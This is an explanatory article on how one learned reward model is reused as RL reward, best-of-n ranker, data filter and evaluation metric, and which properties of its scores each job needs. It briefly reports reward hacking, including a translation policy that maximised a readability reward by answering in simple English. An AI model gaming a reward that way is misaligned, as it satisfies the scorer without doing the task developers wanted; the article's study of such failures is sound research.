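# Reusing one learned reward model as training reward, best-of-n ranker, data filter and evaluation metric

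## What is a learned reward model, and what jobs is it given?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score for how good the response is. Language model developers need this score because no formula can measure most of what they want from a chatbot, such as a clear explanation or a tactful refusal. People can recognise these qualities, but they are too slow and expensive to rate the hundreds of thousands of responses that a training run can produce. So developers collect a limited number of judgements, from people or from another AI system, and train a network to imitate them.

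The best-known use of a learned reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Because the reward model can score any response to any prompt, developers often also use it to pick the best of several candidate answers, select examples for a training set, and check whether a new version of the system is better than the old one.

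The *policy* is the language model that developers are training or sampling from. *Scorer* is another word for reward model. *True quality* is whatever the score ought to track; researchers measure it by careful human rating, by checking answers for correctness or, in simulations, with a stronger reference scorer. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) gives the usual formal definition of a reward model as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a real number, where a higher number means a preferable response for a fixed prompt. This definition covers only the order of responses to one prompt, not comparisons between prompts.

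### Fitting a score to comparisons

A reward model is usually trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, describes a typical collection effort. Annotators wrote a prompt, read responses from two variants of the model, picked the better one, and marked how much better it was on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta gathered more than a million such comparisons, and preferred them to other kinds of rating mainly because they allowed a wider variety of prompts.

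Choices are not yet scores. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in a few lines. Suppose each response has a hidden positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B is A's share of the total, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Now write each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) gives

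P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 means about 0.73, and a gap of 3 about 0.95.

To build the network, developers take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all pairs:

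loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

For example, an annotator compares two answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" and prefers the first. If the network scores the answers 1.5 and 0.5, the gap is 1, the probability of the annotator's choice is 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731, or 0.313. If the scores were swapped, the gap would be −1, the probability 0.269 and the loss 1.313. Training widens the gap, with a push proportional to the probability that the network still gives to the rejected answer (0.269 with the original scores), so a pair with a gap of 3 and a loss of 0.049 hardly moves the weights. The loss depends only on the gap, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give a loss of 0.313.

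Developers vary the recipe without changing that. Touvron and colleagues subtract a margin from the gap and make it larger where annotators reported a clearer preference, so those pairs need a wider gap. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its model for businesses, replaces the all-or-nothing label with a target probability of 0.999 for pairs with a gold-standard label and 0.5 for gold-standard ties.

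Reward models often disagree with human annotators, partly because people disagree with each other about close calls. On a held-out test of helpfulness, Touvron and colleagues' helpfulness reward model picked the annotator's preferred response 63.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Its accuracy was 80.7% when the annotator had rated the preferred response significantly better, and 54.7% when the annotator had rated the difference negligible.

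Some scorers are built without preference pairs. An *outcome reward model* rates a complete solution, typically with the probability that its final answer is correct. It is trained on single solutions labeled right or wrong. A *process reward model* rates each step of a solution. Its labels come from human annotators or from sampling many continuations of a partial solution and counting how often they reach the right answer, a method explained in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025). A *judge* is a general language model that developers prompt, and sometimes train, to score or compare responses. It writes its verdict as text, often after some reasoning, and a program extracts the score or the winner.

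### Four jobs for one number

**Training reward.** Reinforcement learning trains the policy to raise the reward model's score. The policy generates a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. The algorithm then makes that response more probable if the score is above some baseline and less probable if it is below. The cycle repeats with the updated policy. In Llama 2, each cycle used a batch of 512 and a run lasted 200 to 400 cycles, or roughly 100,000 to 200,000 scored responses.

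Left alone, this process will find responses that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from, and maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and π₀ the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, averaged over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree. The constant β sets how heavily the policy is penalised for drifting from the starting model. Touvron and colleagues used 0.01 for their smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. These penalties are small. At 0.01, a response that has become a thousand times more probable loses about 0.07 points, on a scale of standardised reward scores.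 They report that the penalty steadied training and reduced reward hacking, in which responses get high scores from the reward model but low marks from human evaluators.

Two common algorithms are proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO, which Meta used for Llama 2, compares each score with a forecast from a second learned network and clips every update to limit how far a single step moves the policy. GRPO has no forecasting network and compares each response's score with the scores of the other responses the policy has just sampled for the same prompt. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO for a model trained at Amazon.

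In **best-of-n** sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system returns the one with the highest score. No training is involved. This requires n generations instead of one, and the returns diminish as n grows. Touvron and colleagues plotted scores for up to 100 samples per prompt and found that the median stayed flat while the maximum kept rising. They interpreted the gap between the two curves as the potential gain from selection. That gain is in reward model score, though, and true quality may not improve with it.

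**Data filter.** Developers can use the reward model's scores to choose what a later model trains on, in at least three ways. With a threshold, they keep examples that score above a fixed value; *Command A* describes dropping prompts whose responses had a low average reward. With a top-k rule, they sample several responses to each prompt and keep the k highest-scoring, whatever their absolute scores. When k is 1, this is best-of-n with the winner added to a training set, often called rejection sampling. They can also create preference pairs by labeling the highest-scoring response to a prompt "chosen" and the lowest "rejected", then train a policy on those labels as if a person had supplied them. Of the three methods, only a threshold compares responses to different prompts.

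**Evaluation metric.** The developer runs a finished or half-finished system on a fixed set of prompts, scores its responses with the reward model and reports either the average score or a win rate, the share of prompts on which its response outscores a rival's. The developer then uses the result to make decisions about whole systems, such as which version to keep, whether a recent change helped and what to announce.

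### How one scorer came to do several of them

Meta's Llama 2 project used its reward models for three of these jobs. It trained one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two aims sometimes conflict and are hard for a single model to learn together. The first job was rejection sampling, in which the team sampled several responses to each prompt and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring one. They sampled only from the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on the selected responses too, so the reward models' choices affected every model size. Rejection sampling was the only method until the fourth of five rounds, after which the team ran PPO on top of it, with the reward models supplying the training reward. In that reward, the safety score took precedence on prompts tagged as risky and wherever it fell below 0.15, which meant using the score as an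 absolute level. At that cut-off, 89% of the flagged responses in a test set were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe responses were missed.

The third job was tracking progress. Each round produced several candidate models, and human evaluation of all of them would have been slow and expensive. The team first checked how much the candidates' scores from the latest reward models had risen, and reserved human evaluation for the major versions.

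Touvron and colleagues checked whether reward models trained only on comparisons could reliably score single responses. They collected test prompts for helpfulness and safety, asked three annotators to rate the quality of the answers on a 7-point scale, and compared the ratings with the reward models' scores. They judged the reward models well calibrated overall, meaning that higher scores went with higher human ratings. They concluded that the reward could serve "as a point-wise metric", that is, as a measure of one response by itself.

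The finding is evidence for reuse, but only of reward models that are retrained as the policy changes. Before each round, Meta gathered fresh comparisons from the newest version of the policy and retrained the reward models on them, because accuracy can fall quickly once a policy's responses stop resembling the training data. The finding is weak evidence about a frozen reward model whose policy has trained against it for a long time. Touvron and colleagues cited Goodhart's law as a concern, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They watched a second, more general reward model for signs of divergence and found none.

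They also conceded that their reward models might favour their own chat model, so they had GPT-4 judge the comparison with ChatGPT as well. Llama 2's lead shrank, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. Human raters, on a different set of about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, gave the largest model 36% wins and 31.5% ties against ChatGPT, so it won roughly 53% of the comparisons that had a winner. The GPT-4 and human results aren't exactly comparable because the prompts differ, but the lead looks smaller when the judge is less closely connected to the model's training.

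Other developers also saved effort by giving one reward model several jobs. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes a mathematical reward model that the team built from the start both to select fine-tuning data and to provide a reinforcement learning signal. A 2025 survey by Zhong and colleagues sorts the uses of reward models into data selection, policy training and inference. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark for reward models, opens with much the same list.

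*Command A* documents about as thorough a case of reuse as any. Cohere trained a Bradley-Terry reward model in two stages, first on about 4 million lower-quality pairs with labels from an ensemble of other reward models, then on about 350,000 high-quality ones, and the report gives its purposes in one breath: online preference learning, evaluation and data filtering. The final "polishing" phase shows how closely the jobs can follow one another. The team

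- sampled four responses to each prompt, ranked them by score and fine-tuned the policy on the winners;
- built preference pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and dropped the prompts with low average reward;
- took further pairs for mathematics, code and instruction-following, whose labels came from correctness checks, and threw out any pair that the reward model ranked the other way;
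- ran online reinforcement learning, with two fresh responses per prompt.

They went back and forth between the last kind of training and the offline pairs until human preference for the model stopped improving, and found that alternating helped against reward hacking. Elsewhere in the same project, reward models selected multilingual answers from a pool that several expert models had written, and chose among candidate question-and-answer pairs for long documents. (The published comparisons with rival systems rest on other things: benchmarks, human raters and language-model judges.)

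Language-model judges are now used for the same jobs. NVIDIA used them to filter simulated tool-use conversations for its model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), removing those in which a participant acted against its assigned goal. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a trained judge supplies the training reward. For every pair of responses to a prompt, it reasons about the two responses, scores each and ranks them.

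Amazon's Rufus-Air, from September 2026, is a simpler arrangement that uses an off-the-shelf reward model. Chang and colleagues first used this open model to inspect three public preference datasets. In one, the preferred responses averaged 17.06 and the rejected ones 12.08; in another, the preferred responses averaged −4.23. They warn against ranking the datasets by these numbers, because Bradley-Terry scores have no shared zero. They then trained the policy against the same reward model, on prompts from the dataset with the negative averages, and tracked its score on separate prompts as a diagnostic. For the reported result they used a different judge, and the win rate on hard prompts rose from 83.06% before this stage to 89.05% after it. The training reward also included a penalty on over-long responses, which applied only where the raw score was positive. The penalty therefore depended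 on where zero fell, which the fitting loss had not fixed.

The loss depends only on the gap between two scores for the same prompt, and developers choose it once, before they use the model for any job. They then maximise the score in training, rank candidate responses by it, set cut-offs on it to filter data, and average it across prompts to compare systems. How much of what those uses require does fitting pairwise gaps provide?

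## Which properties of a score does each job require?

Two reward models can fit the same preference data equally well and still give different scores. Whether the difference matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) offers a general way to check whether it matters for a given use.

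They start from a true reward function R. A data source is a function f, where f(R) is everything that a learner could observe about R with unlimited data. Several reward functions may produce the same data, so f sorts all possible reward functions into groups, and no amount of that data can separate the members of a group. Skalse and colleagues call this sorting an *invariance partition*. A use of the reward is also a function, g, whose result might be a trained policy or a filtered dataset. It has its own invariance partition, which groups the reward functions that lead to the same result. The data are good enough for the use if, for every pair of reward functions,

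f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

It makes no difference which of the indistinguishable reward functions the learner finds. Similarly, a thermometer with an unknown error in its zero point can be used to find which of two rooms is warmer, and by how many degrees, but not to predict frost.

Developers have to check a reward model's scores separately for each job, because the same trained model can have the properties one job requires and lack those required by another.

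### What pairwise comparisons leave open

Take a trained reward model r and add to every score an amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt x. (This f is an ordinary number for each prompt, and has nothing to do with the data source above.) The Bradley-Terry probability that a judge prefers response A to response B becomes

σ([r(x, A) + f(x)] − [r(x, B) + f(x)]) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

The added amount f(x), called a *prompt offset*, cancels, so the loss stays the same. The offset could be +50 for a recipe request and −3 for a question about code.

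Asking annotators to rank many responses to a prompt does not help compare scores across prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduces a way to train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, includes a proof that adding any function of the prompt, f(x), to the reward leaves the probabilities of full rankings unchanged. Each step of the ranking model is a ratio of exponentials, so the added term multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp(f(x)), which cancels.

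Sports leagues have the same problem. If a chain of matches links every team to every other, the results can place all the teams on one scale with an arbitrary zero point. If two leagues never meet, the results can't show which is stronger. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn preference strength, applies this classical result to reward models, noting that if annotators compare items only within a domain such as code, the data gives no basis for comparing scores between domains. Standard preference data compares responses only within a prompt, so each prompt is like a separate league. The network still outputs some offset for each prompt, but the loss does not depend on it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

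In principle, the comparisons determine the gaps between scores for the same prompt because judges are inconsistent. If annotators always chose the better response, however slight its advantage, their choices would reveal the order of the responses but not the distances between them. If they instead choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 95% of the time, C is further behind A than B is, and the Bradley-Terry model converts the percentages into gaps of 1 and 3. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result and warn that it depends heavily on the assumed form of the noise.

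*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows that the Bradley-Terry formula follows if the differences between annotators' personal biases have a logistic distribution. A Gaussian distribution is just as natural an assumption, but it gives different score gaps for the same preferences. Under the logistic assumption, the gap for a 99% preference is 4.2 times the gap for a 75% preference (4.60 versus 1.10). Under the Gaussian assumption, it is 3.4 times as large (2.33 versus 0.67). The order of the scores stays the same, but their spacing partly reflects a choice that the developer made before seeing any data.

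Three changes to a score therefore keep the order of responses to each prompt. A developer can add a prompt offset, change the scale by multiplying all scores by the same positive number, or change the shape by applying the same strictly increasing curved function, such as a square root, to all of them. Pairwise data do not determine the offsets, and they determine scale and shape only as far as the Bradley-Terry assumptions hold.

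### What selection and training tolerate

Best-of-n tolerates all three changes, because the highest-scoring response stays the highest. It would even tolerate a different increasing function for each prompt. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, a paper on training policies for use with best-of-n, give the exact effect of selection. If no two responses tie, best-of-n returns response y with probability

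n · π(y | x) · C(x, y)ⁿ⁻¹

where π(y | x) is the policy's own probability of writing y, and C(x, y) is the chance that y outscores another response from the same policy. With n = 4, a response that beats 90% of the others becomes 4 × 0.9³, or 2.9, times as likely, while a middling response becomes half as likely. The scores enter only through C, which is a rank.

Reinforcement learning is more demanding. The policy that maximises the usual objective, the average score minus the KL penalty, is

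π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. An offset multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by exp(f(x)/β). It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so the two cancel and the best policy stays the same. (*Direct Preference Optimization* contains this proof too.) Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β, so a developer who tunes β for the particular reward model can compensate for a change of scale.

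Changes of shape have no such remedy. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two very good responses, which judges prefer to a reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. Their Bradley-Terry scores differ by 2.3, so training to the optimum with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the better response against the other by 10. Replacing each score with the logarithm of the response's probability of beating the reference keeps the order the same but reduces the factor to 1.01. With β = 0.1, the two factors are about ten billion and 1.09.

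Wang and colleagues prefer the smaller factor. They argue that if the reference is already good, a person would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and that a learned reward model probably can't detect it reliably. Their example also has a problem that better data would not solve. A Bradley-Terry score measures the log-odds of winning a comparison, and even when the fit is perfect, those log-odds may not rise in proportion to what the developer wants more of.

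Practical algorithms only approximate the optimum, and they differ in how they treat the scores. PPO's forecasting network has to learn each prompt's offset before it can subtract it. GRPO removes the offset by subtracting the average score of each prompt's group of responses, then removes the scale by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that with groups of two, only the order is left, because the better response gets +1 and the worse −1 whether the gap was 0.01 or 10. In variants of GRPO that leave out the division, the size of the gaps matters again, and so does the reward variance, which measures how widely the scores of the policy's own responses to one prompt are spread.

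In larger groups, the relative spacing of the scores affects training even after dividing by the standard deviation. Four responses with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 get normalised values of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so training makes the third response more likely. If the top score is 10 instead of 4, the order is the same but the values are −0.85, −0.57, −0.28 and 1.70, so training makes the third response less likely.

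Developers often add other terms to the reward, such as a second reward model or a penalty for length. In a plain sum, an offset f(x) still cancels because it is the same for every response to the prompt. But the scale of the scores matters, because it changes their weight relative to the other terms. A fixed penalty of 0.5 outweighs a gap of 0.3 between two responses' scores, but not the gap of 0.6 that results from doubling the scores.

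GRPO's normalisation does not solve this, because it is applied after the rewards are added. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that the reward with the larger spread dominates the total. For two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, their formula gives correlations with the training signal of 0.20 and 0.98. They also trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more, and readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model got a nearly perfect readability score by replying in simple English. A separate judge preferred the trained model to the original only 35.6% of the time. When they normalised each reward before adding the two, the figure was 68.8%.

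The shape of a score also matters when scores are added. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while a second beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their Bradley-Terry scores have equal sums, so training on the sum would not favour the first response, even though it does well on both.

Offsets matter when a rule depends on the level of a raw score, as Rufus-Air's length penalty and Llama 2's safety cut-off did. Adding 1 to every score for a prompt would change which responses such rules affect. Wang and colleagues note that any nonlinear transformation is also sensitive to offsets, so they subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt before applying their own transformation.

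### What filters and metrics tolerate

Filters that select responses within each prompt, either as the top k or as chosen and rejected pairs, need only the order within that prompt, as best-of-n does. But pooling the responses to all prompts and keeping the top 30% compares scores across prompts, so an offset to one prompt's scores can move all of its responses into or out of the dataset. Pooling tolerates a change of scale or shape if the change is the same for all prompts. A fixed cut-off, such as keeping everything above 2, tolerates none of these changes.

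In practice, cut-offs do transfer poorly to new datasets. In *Poolwise*, which presents a method for evaluating reward models as filters, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested six open reward models on HelpSteer, a dataset of responses with human ratings. For each model, they chose the cut-off that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the data, and it kept 26–35% in the other half. On a later dataset, HelpSteer2, the same cut-offs kept 46–60% for five of the six models. Some of the increase may be justified, since the responses in HelpSteer2 come from different sources, but a developer who reused the cut-off would still keep far more data than planned.

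For evaluation, a lot depends on whether the systems answer the same prompts. If they do, each prompt contributes the difference between two scores, and its offset cancels. If they don't, the offsets stay in the averages. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took five language models and gave each one of four mixes of prompts at random, 20 times over. Depending on the reward model, the ranking by average score differed from the ranking on the full set of prompts in anywhere from 0 to 12 of the 20 trials. (A language model can also be better at some prompts than others, so offsets need not explain all of this.)

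Even when two systems answer the same prompts, a nonlinear change to the scores that preserves their order can alter which system has the higher average. A win rate avoids this problem because it counts only which response scored higher on each prompt, but it treats narrow and wide wins the same. A pass rate, the share of responses above a fixed score, requires that score to represent the same quality wherever it is applied.

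The table shows whether the result of each use stays the same under each change.

| Use of the score | Prompt offset | Change of scale | Change of shape | What the score must get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Same | Same | Same | Order within each prompt |
| Training with a KL penalty, at the optimum | Same | Same if β changes to match | Differs | Gaps within each prompt |
| GRPO, groups of two | Same | Same | Same | Order within each prompt |
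| GRPO, larger groups | Same | Same | Differs | Relative gaps within each prompt |
| Plain sum with other rewards or penalties | Same | Differs | Differs | Gaps, in units that match the other terms |
| Reward rule triggered at a fixed score | Differs | Differs | Differs | Absolute level |
| Filter: top k per prompt, or chosen and rejected pairs | Same | Same | Same | Order within each prompt |
| Filter: top share of a pool of prompts | Differs | Same | Same | Order across prompts |
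| Filter: fixed cut-off | Differs | Differs | Differs | Absolute level |
| Metric: difference in average score, same prompts | Same | Same sign, different size | Differs | Gaps, in units that mean the same on every prompt |
| Metric: win rate, same prompts | Same | Same | Same | Order within each prompt |
| Metric: pass rate | Differs | Differs | Differs | Absolute level |

### An example with four responses

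Four responses illustrate most of this. Responses a and b answer prompt 1 and have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.5. Responses c and d answer prompt 2 and have true qualities of 0.4 and 0.1.

| | a (prompt 1) | b (prompt 1) | c (prompt 2) | d (prompt 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| With offsets of −1 and +1 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Square root of true quality | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.32 |

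Suppose first that a reward model has learned every gap perfectly but has offsets of −1 on prompt 1 and +1 on prompt 2. Best-of-2 still returns a and c, the right choices. A filter that keeps the top half of the pool should keep a and b, whose average quality is 0.70, but with these scores it keeps c and d, whose average is 0.25. No test of within-prompt accuracy would detect this error, because the reward model orders every pair within a prompt and predicts every preference probability correctly.

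A reward model that outputs the square root of the true quality has the opposite strengths. It ranks all four responses correctly, including across prompts, so both best-of-2 and the filter work. But suppose the developer uses it to compare a system that wrote a and d with one that wrote b and c. Their true averages are 0.50 and 0.45, so the first system is better, but their average scores are 0.63 and 0.67, so the second appears better. The square root compresses differences at the top of the range, so a's lead over b shrinks from 0.40 to 0.24, while c's lead over d grows slightly, from 0.30 to 0.32. The win rate is 50% on either set of scores, since each system wins one prompt.

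The same compression affects training. If β = 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to write either response to a prompt, the optimal policy for the true qualities favours a over b by 55 to 1 and c over d by 20 to 1. With the square roots, the odds are 11 to 1 and 24 to 1. The policy still moves in the right direction on both prompts, but it moves further on the one where the true difference in quality is smaller.

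### Three meanings of calibration

Researchers often say that a job needs a "calibrated" score, and they mean different things by it.

Pooled filters need scores that are comparable across prompts, so that equal scores indicate equal quality whatever the prompt. A second property is that score gaps match preference probabilities, so that when two responses to a prompt differ by 1 point, judges prefer the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss encourages this, but adding a different constant to each prompt's scores leaves the gaps unchanged, so a reward model can predict preferences very well and still be useless for comparing responses to different prompts. Pass rates and fixed cut-offs need a third property, which is that a particular score marks a particular level of quality, for instance that a response scoring 0 has an 80% chance of being acceptable.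 Comparable scores don't guarantee this, because they could all be 3 points too high.

The Llama 2 team checked how well its reward scores were calibrated against human ratings, and the result supports the claim that scores are roughly comparable across prompts. It isn't evidence that the gaps between scores match preference probabilities or that any given cut-off is in the right place.

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't supply an absolute level, so it has to come from another source. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a reward model that outputs an average quality and a standard deviation for each response. Preference data alone leave this model more ambiguous than Bradley-Terry, because the qualities and standard deviations can all grow together without changing any preference. The paper resolves this by adding labels for single responses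 that give the probability that the quality exceeds each of two fixed thresholds, which is enough to determine both the average and the standard deviation. For example, if a response has an 84% chance of exceeding 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding 1, its average and standard deviation must both be 1.

Wang and colleagues use comparisons to decide whether a response is good, by defining "good" as better than a chosen reference response to the same prompt. For harmlessness, the reference is a stock refusal. For helpfulness, the reference score is roughly the 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's own responses to the prompt. Subtracting the reference score r_ref from the response's score r cancels any offset the two share, and σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that the response beats the reference. For helpfulness, however, the standard varies with the prompt, so a poor response can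 count as good where the starting model does badly.

Balashankar and colleagues use "calibrated" in yet another way. A response's calibrated score is the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that it beats. Applying an increasing transformation to the raw scores doesn't change this share. Calibration in this sense also removes any information about which prompts received better responses, which makes the score less suitable for a pooled filter.

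### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that developers don't need most of this, because the purpose of a reward model is to help find better responses. If the learned score is any increasing function of the true one, the response with the highest score is also the best response. They conclude that a reward model only has to order responses correctly, and that predicting preference probabilities is harder and unnecessary. They compare reward models to ordinary classifiers, which are often overconfident but still useful because they are accurate.

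They call the property *order consistency*. The learned score must put any two prompt-response pairs in the same order as the true score. The two pairs may have different prompts, so this is a stronger condition than correctly ordering the responses to each prompt. To pursue it, they replace the Bradley-Terry loss with a standard classifier. Each response becomes a separate example labeled "won" or "lost", and the classifier's log-odds of "won" serve as the score. They compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs covering six language models, with an existing reward model standing in for human annotators. The classifiers generally picked better responses than the Bradley-Terry models, especially when many labels were wrong, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% were wrong.

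Order consistency is enough for best-of-n, for win rates, for GRPO with groups of two and for every filter in the table except a fixed cut-off. The other uses need more. The square-root scores in the example are fully order consistent but still reverse the comparison of the two systems. Sun and colleagues write that a change in preference probabilities "won't affect optimization results". This is true if optimising means finding the single best response, but not for training with a KL penalty, where the best policy gives each response a probability that depends on exp(r/β).

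Their experiments can't settle the question, because they judged every reward model by best-of-500. They chose it because best-of-n needs no tuning and running PPO 12,000 times would have taken far too much compute. But best-of-500 depends only on how a reward model orders the responses to each prompt, so one with badly distorted gaps between scores would have done just as well as one with accurate gaps and the same ordering.

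Standard preference data contain no information about order across prompts, so it would have to come from another source. Sun and colleagues tried having the simulated annotators compare responses to different prompts. The resulting reward models did better at best-of-500, mainly where the responses to each prompt were close in quality. Responses to different prompts tend to be further apart in quality, so annotators mislabel fewer pairs. These comparisons should also constrain the offsets, just as matches between two leagues show which league is stronger. In this experiment, though, the labels came from another reward model's scores, including whatever offsets that model had. Human annotators would have to decide whether a decent poem is better than a decent answer about tax, and it isn't clear how consistently they could do so.

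### Real scorers also make errors

All of these results assume a perfect fit. Skalse and colleagues state that their analysis applies to unlimited data and annotators who behave exactly as the learning algorithm assumes. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examine the second assumption in a related problem, inferring what people want from what they do. They consider it unrealistic to expect any model of human behaviour to be exactly right, so they ask how wrong it can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

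The table therefore shows what a perfect fit would guarantee for each job. A real reward model can do better than that, or it can do worse because it ranks responses in the wrong order. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model disagreed with annotators on more than a third of test pairs, so even best-of-n, the least demanding job, could often fail.

Subtracting each prompt's average score from a reward model's scores can make the model a worse data filter. On HelpSteer2, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated that 34–64% of the variation in the six reward models' scores was between prompts, compared with about zero for human ratings of the same responses. They tried subtracting this apparent offset on the original HelpSteer, where human ratings do differ somewhat between prompts. For each prompt, they generated a separate set of responses, averaged their scores and subtracted that average from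 the scores of the responses they were filtering. The order within each prompt did not change, but the filter's choices got worse for all six reward models. The average human rating of the responses it kept fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

Three of the six had been trained only on pairwise preferences, and their losses ranged from 0.15 to 0.33. Their offsets evidently carried information about which prompts had good responses, although the training objective had never rewarded this. This is probably because a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so features it learns to recognise in good answers to one question also raise its scores for good answers to others. The training objective does not ensure that this will happen or that it will carry over to new prompts, so a developer who relies on it has to test it on the data in question.

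## Does accuracy at ranking predict success as a training reward?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of test prompts on which it scores the better response above the alternatives. Measuring the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the RewardBench 2 benchmark takes about eight minutes, whereas testing it in reinforcement learning takes a training run. Accuracy measures only whether responses are in the right order, which is all best-of-n needs, so it ought to predict success there. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores, and it applies the reward model to whatever the policy writes, which may be quite unlike the responses in the test set.

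### One benchmark and two jobs

Malik and colleagues, who built RewardBench 2, checked how well a reward model's score on the benchmark predicts its success as a best-of-n ranker and as a training reward. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with many right answers. In the first five, the reward model must score one right response above three wrong ones, so random scoring would succeed 25% of the time. The team confirmed that the prompts did not overlap with twenty common tests of language models, because overlap could inflate the correlation with those tests.

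For best-of-n, Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models on responses from a single policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned on example answers but not yet on preferences. The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual recall and other skills, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. The average quality of the selected responses correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a weak policy because stronger ones got so many of the 16 responses right that the choice of reward model made little difference.

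They then trained the same starting policy with PPO against each of 17 reward models and averaged each trained policy's scores on nine tests. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1. The table shows results for nine of the 17 reward models. Tulu and Skywork are public collections of preference pairs, and the PPO prompts came from the Tulu collection.

| Base of the reward model | Preference data | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
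|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
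| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Nine of the 17 reward models had a Tulu base, training data that included the Tulu pairs, and no flipped labels. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained against them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the order of the policies did not follow the order of the reward models. Accuracy still mattered below that range, as the worst reward model, with a benchmark score of 6.1, left the policy 16 points worse than it started.

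The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best of the 17 at best-of-16, but it improved the policy by only 0.4 points in PPO. It was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and Malik and colleagues found the same weakness in the two other reward models with that base. Two models with a Tulu base but trained only on Skywork data also did poorly in PPO, though by less. Excluding the three models with flipped labels, the benchmark scores of the other 14 have a correlation of 0.66 with the best-of-16 results and −0.72 with the PPO results. The second correlation is negative because the mismatched reward models have high benchmark scores but do badly in PPO.

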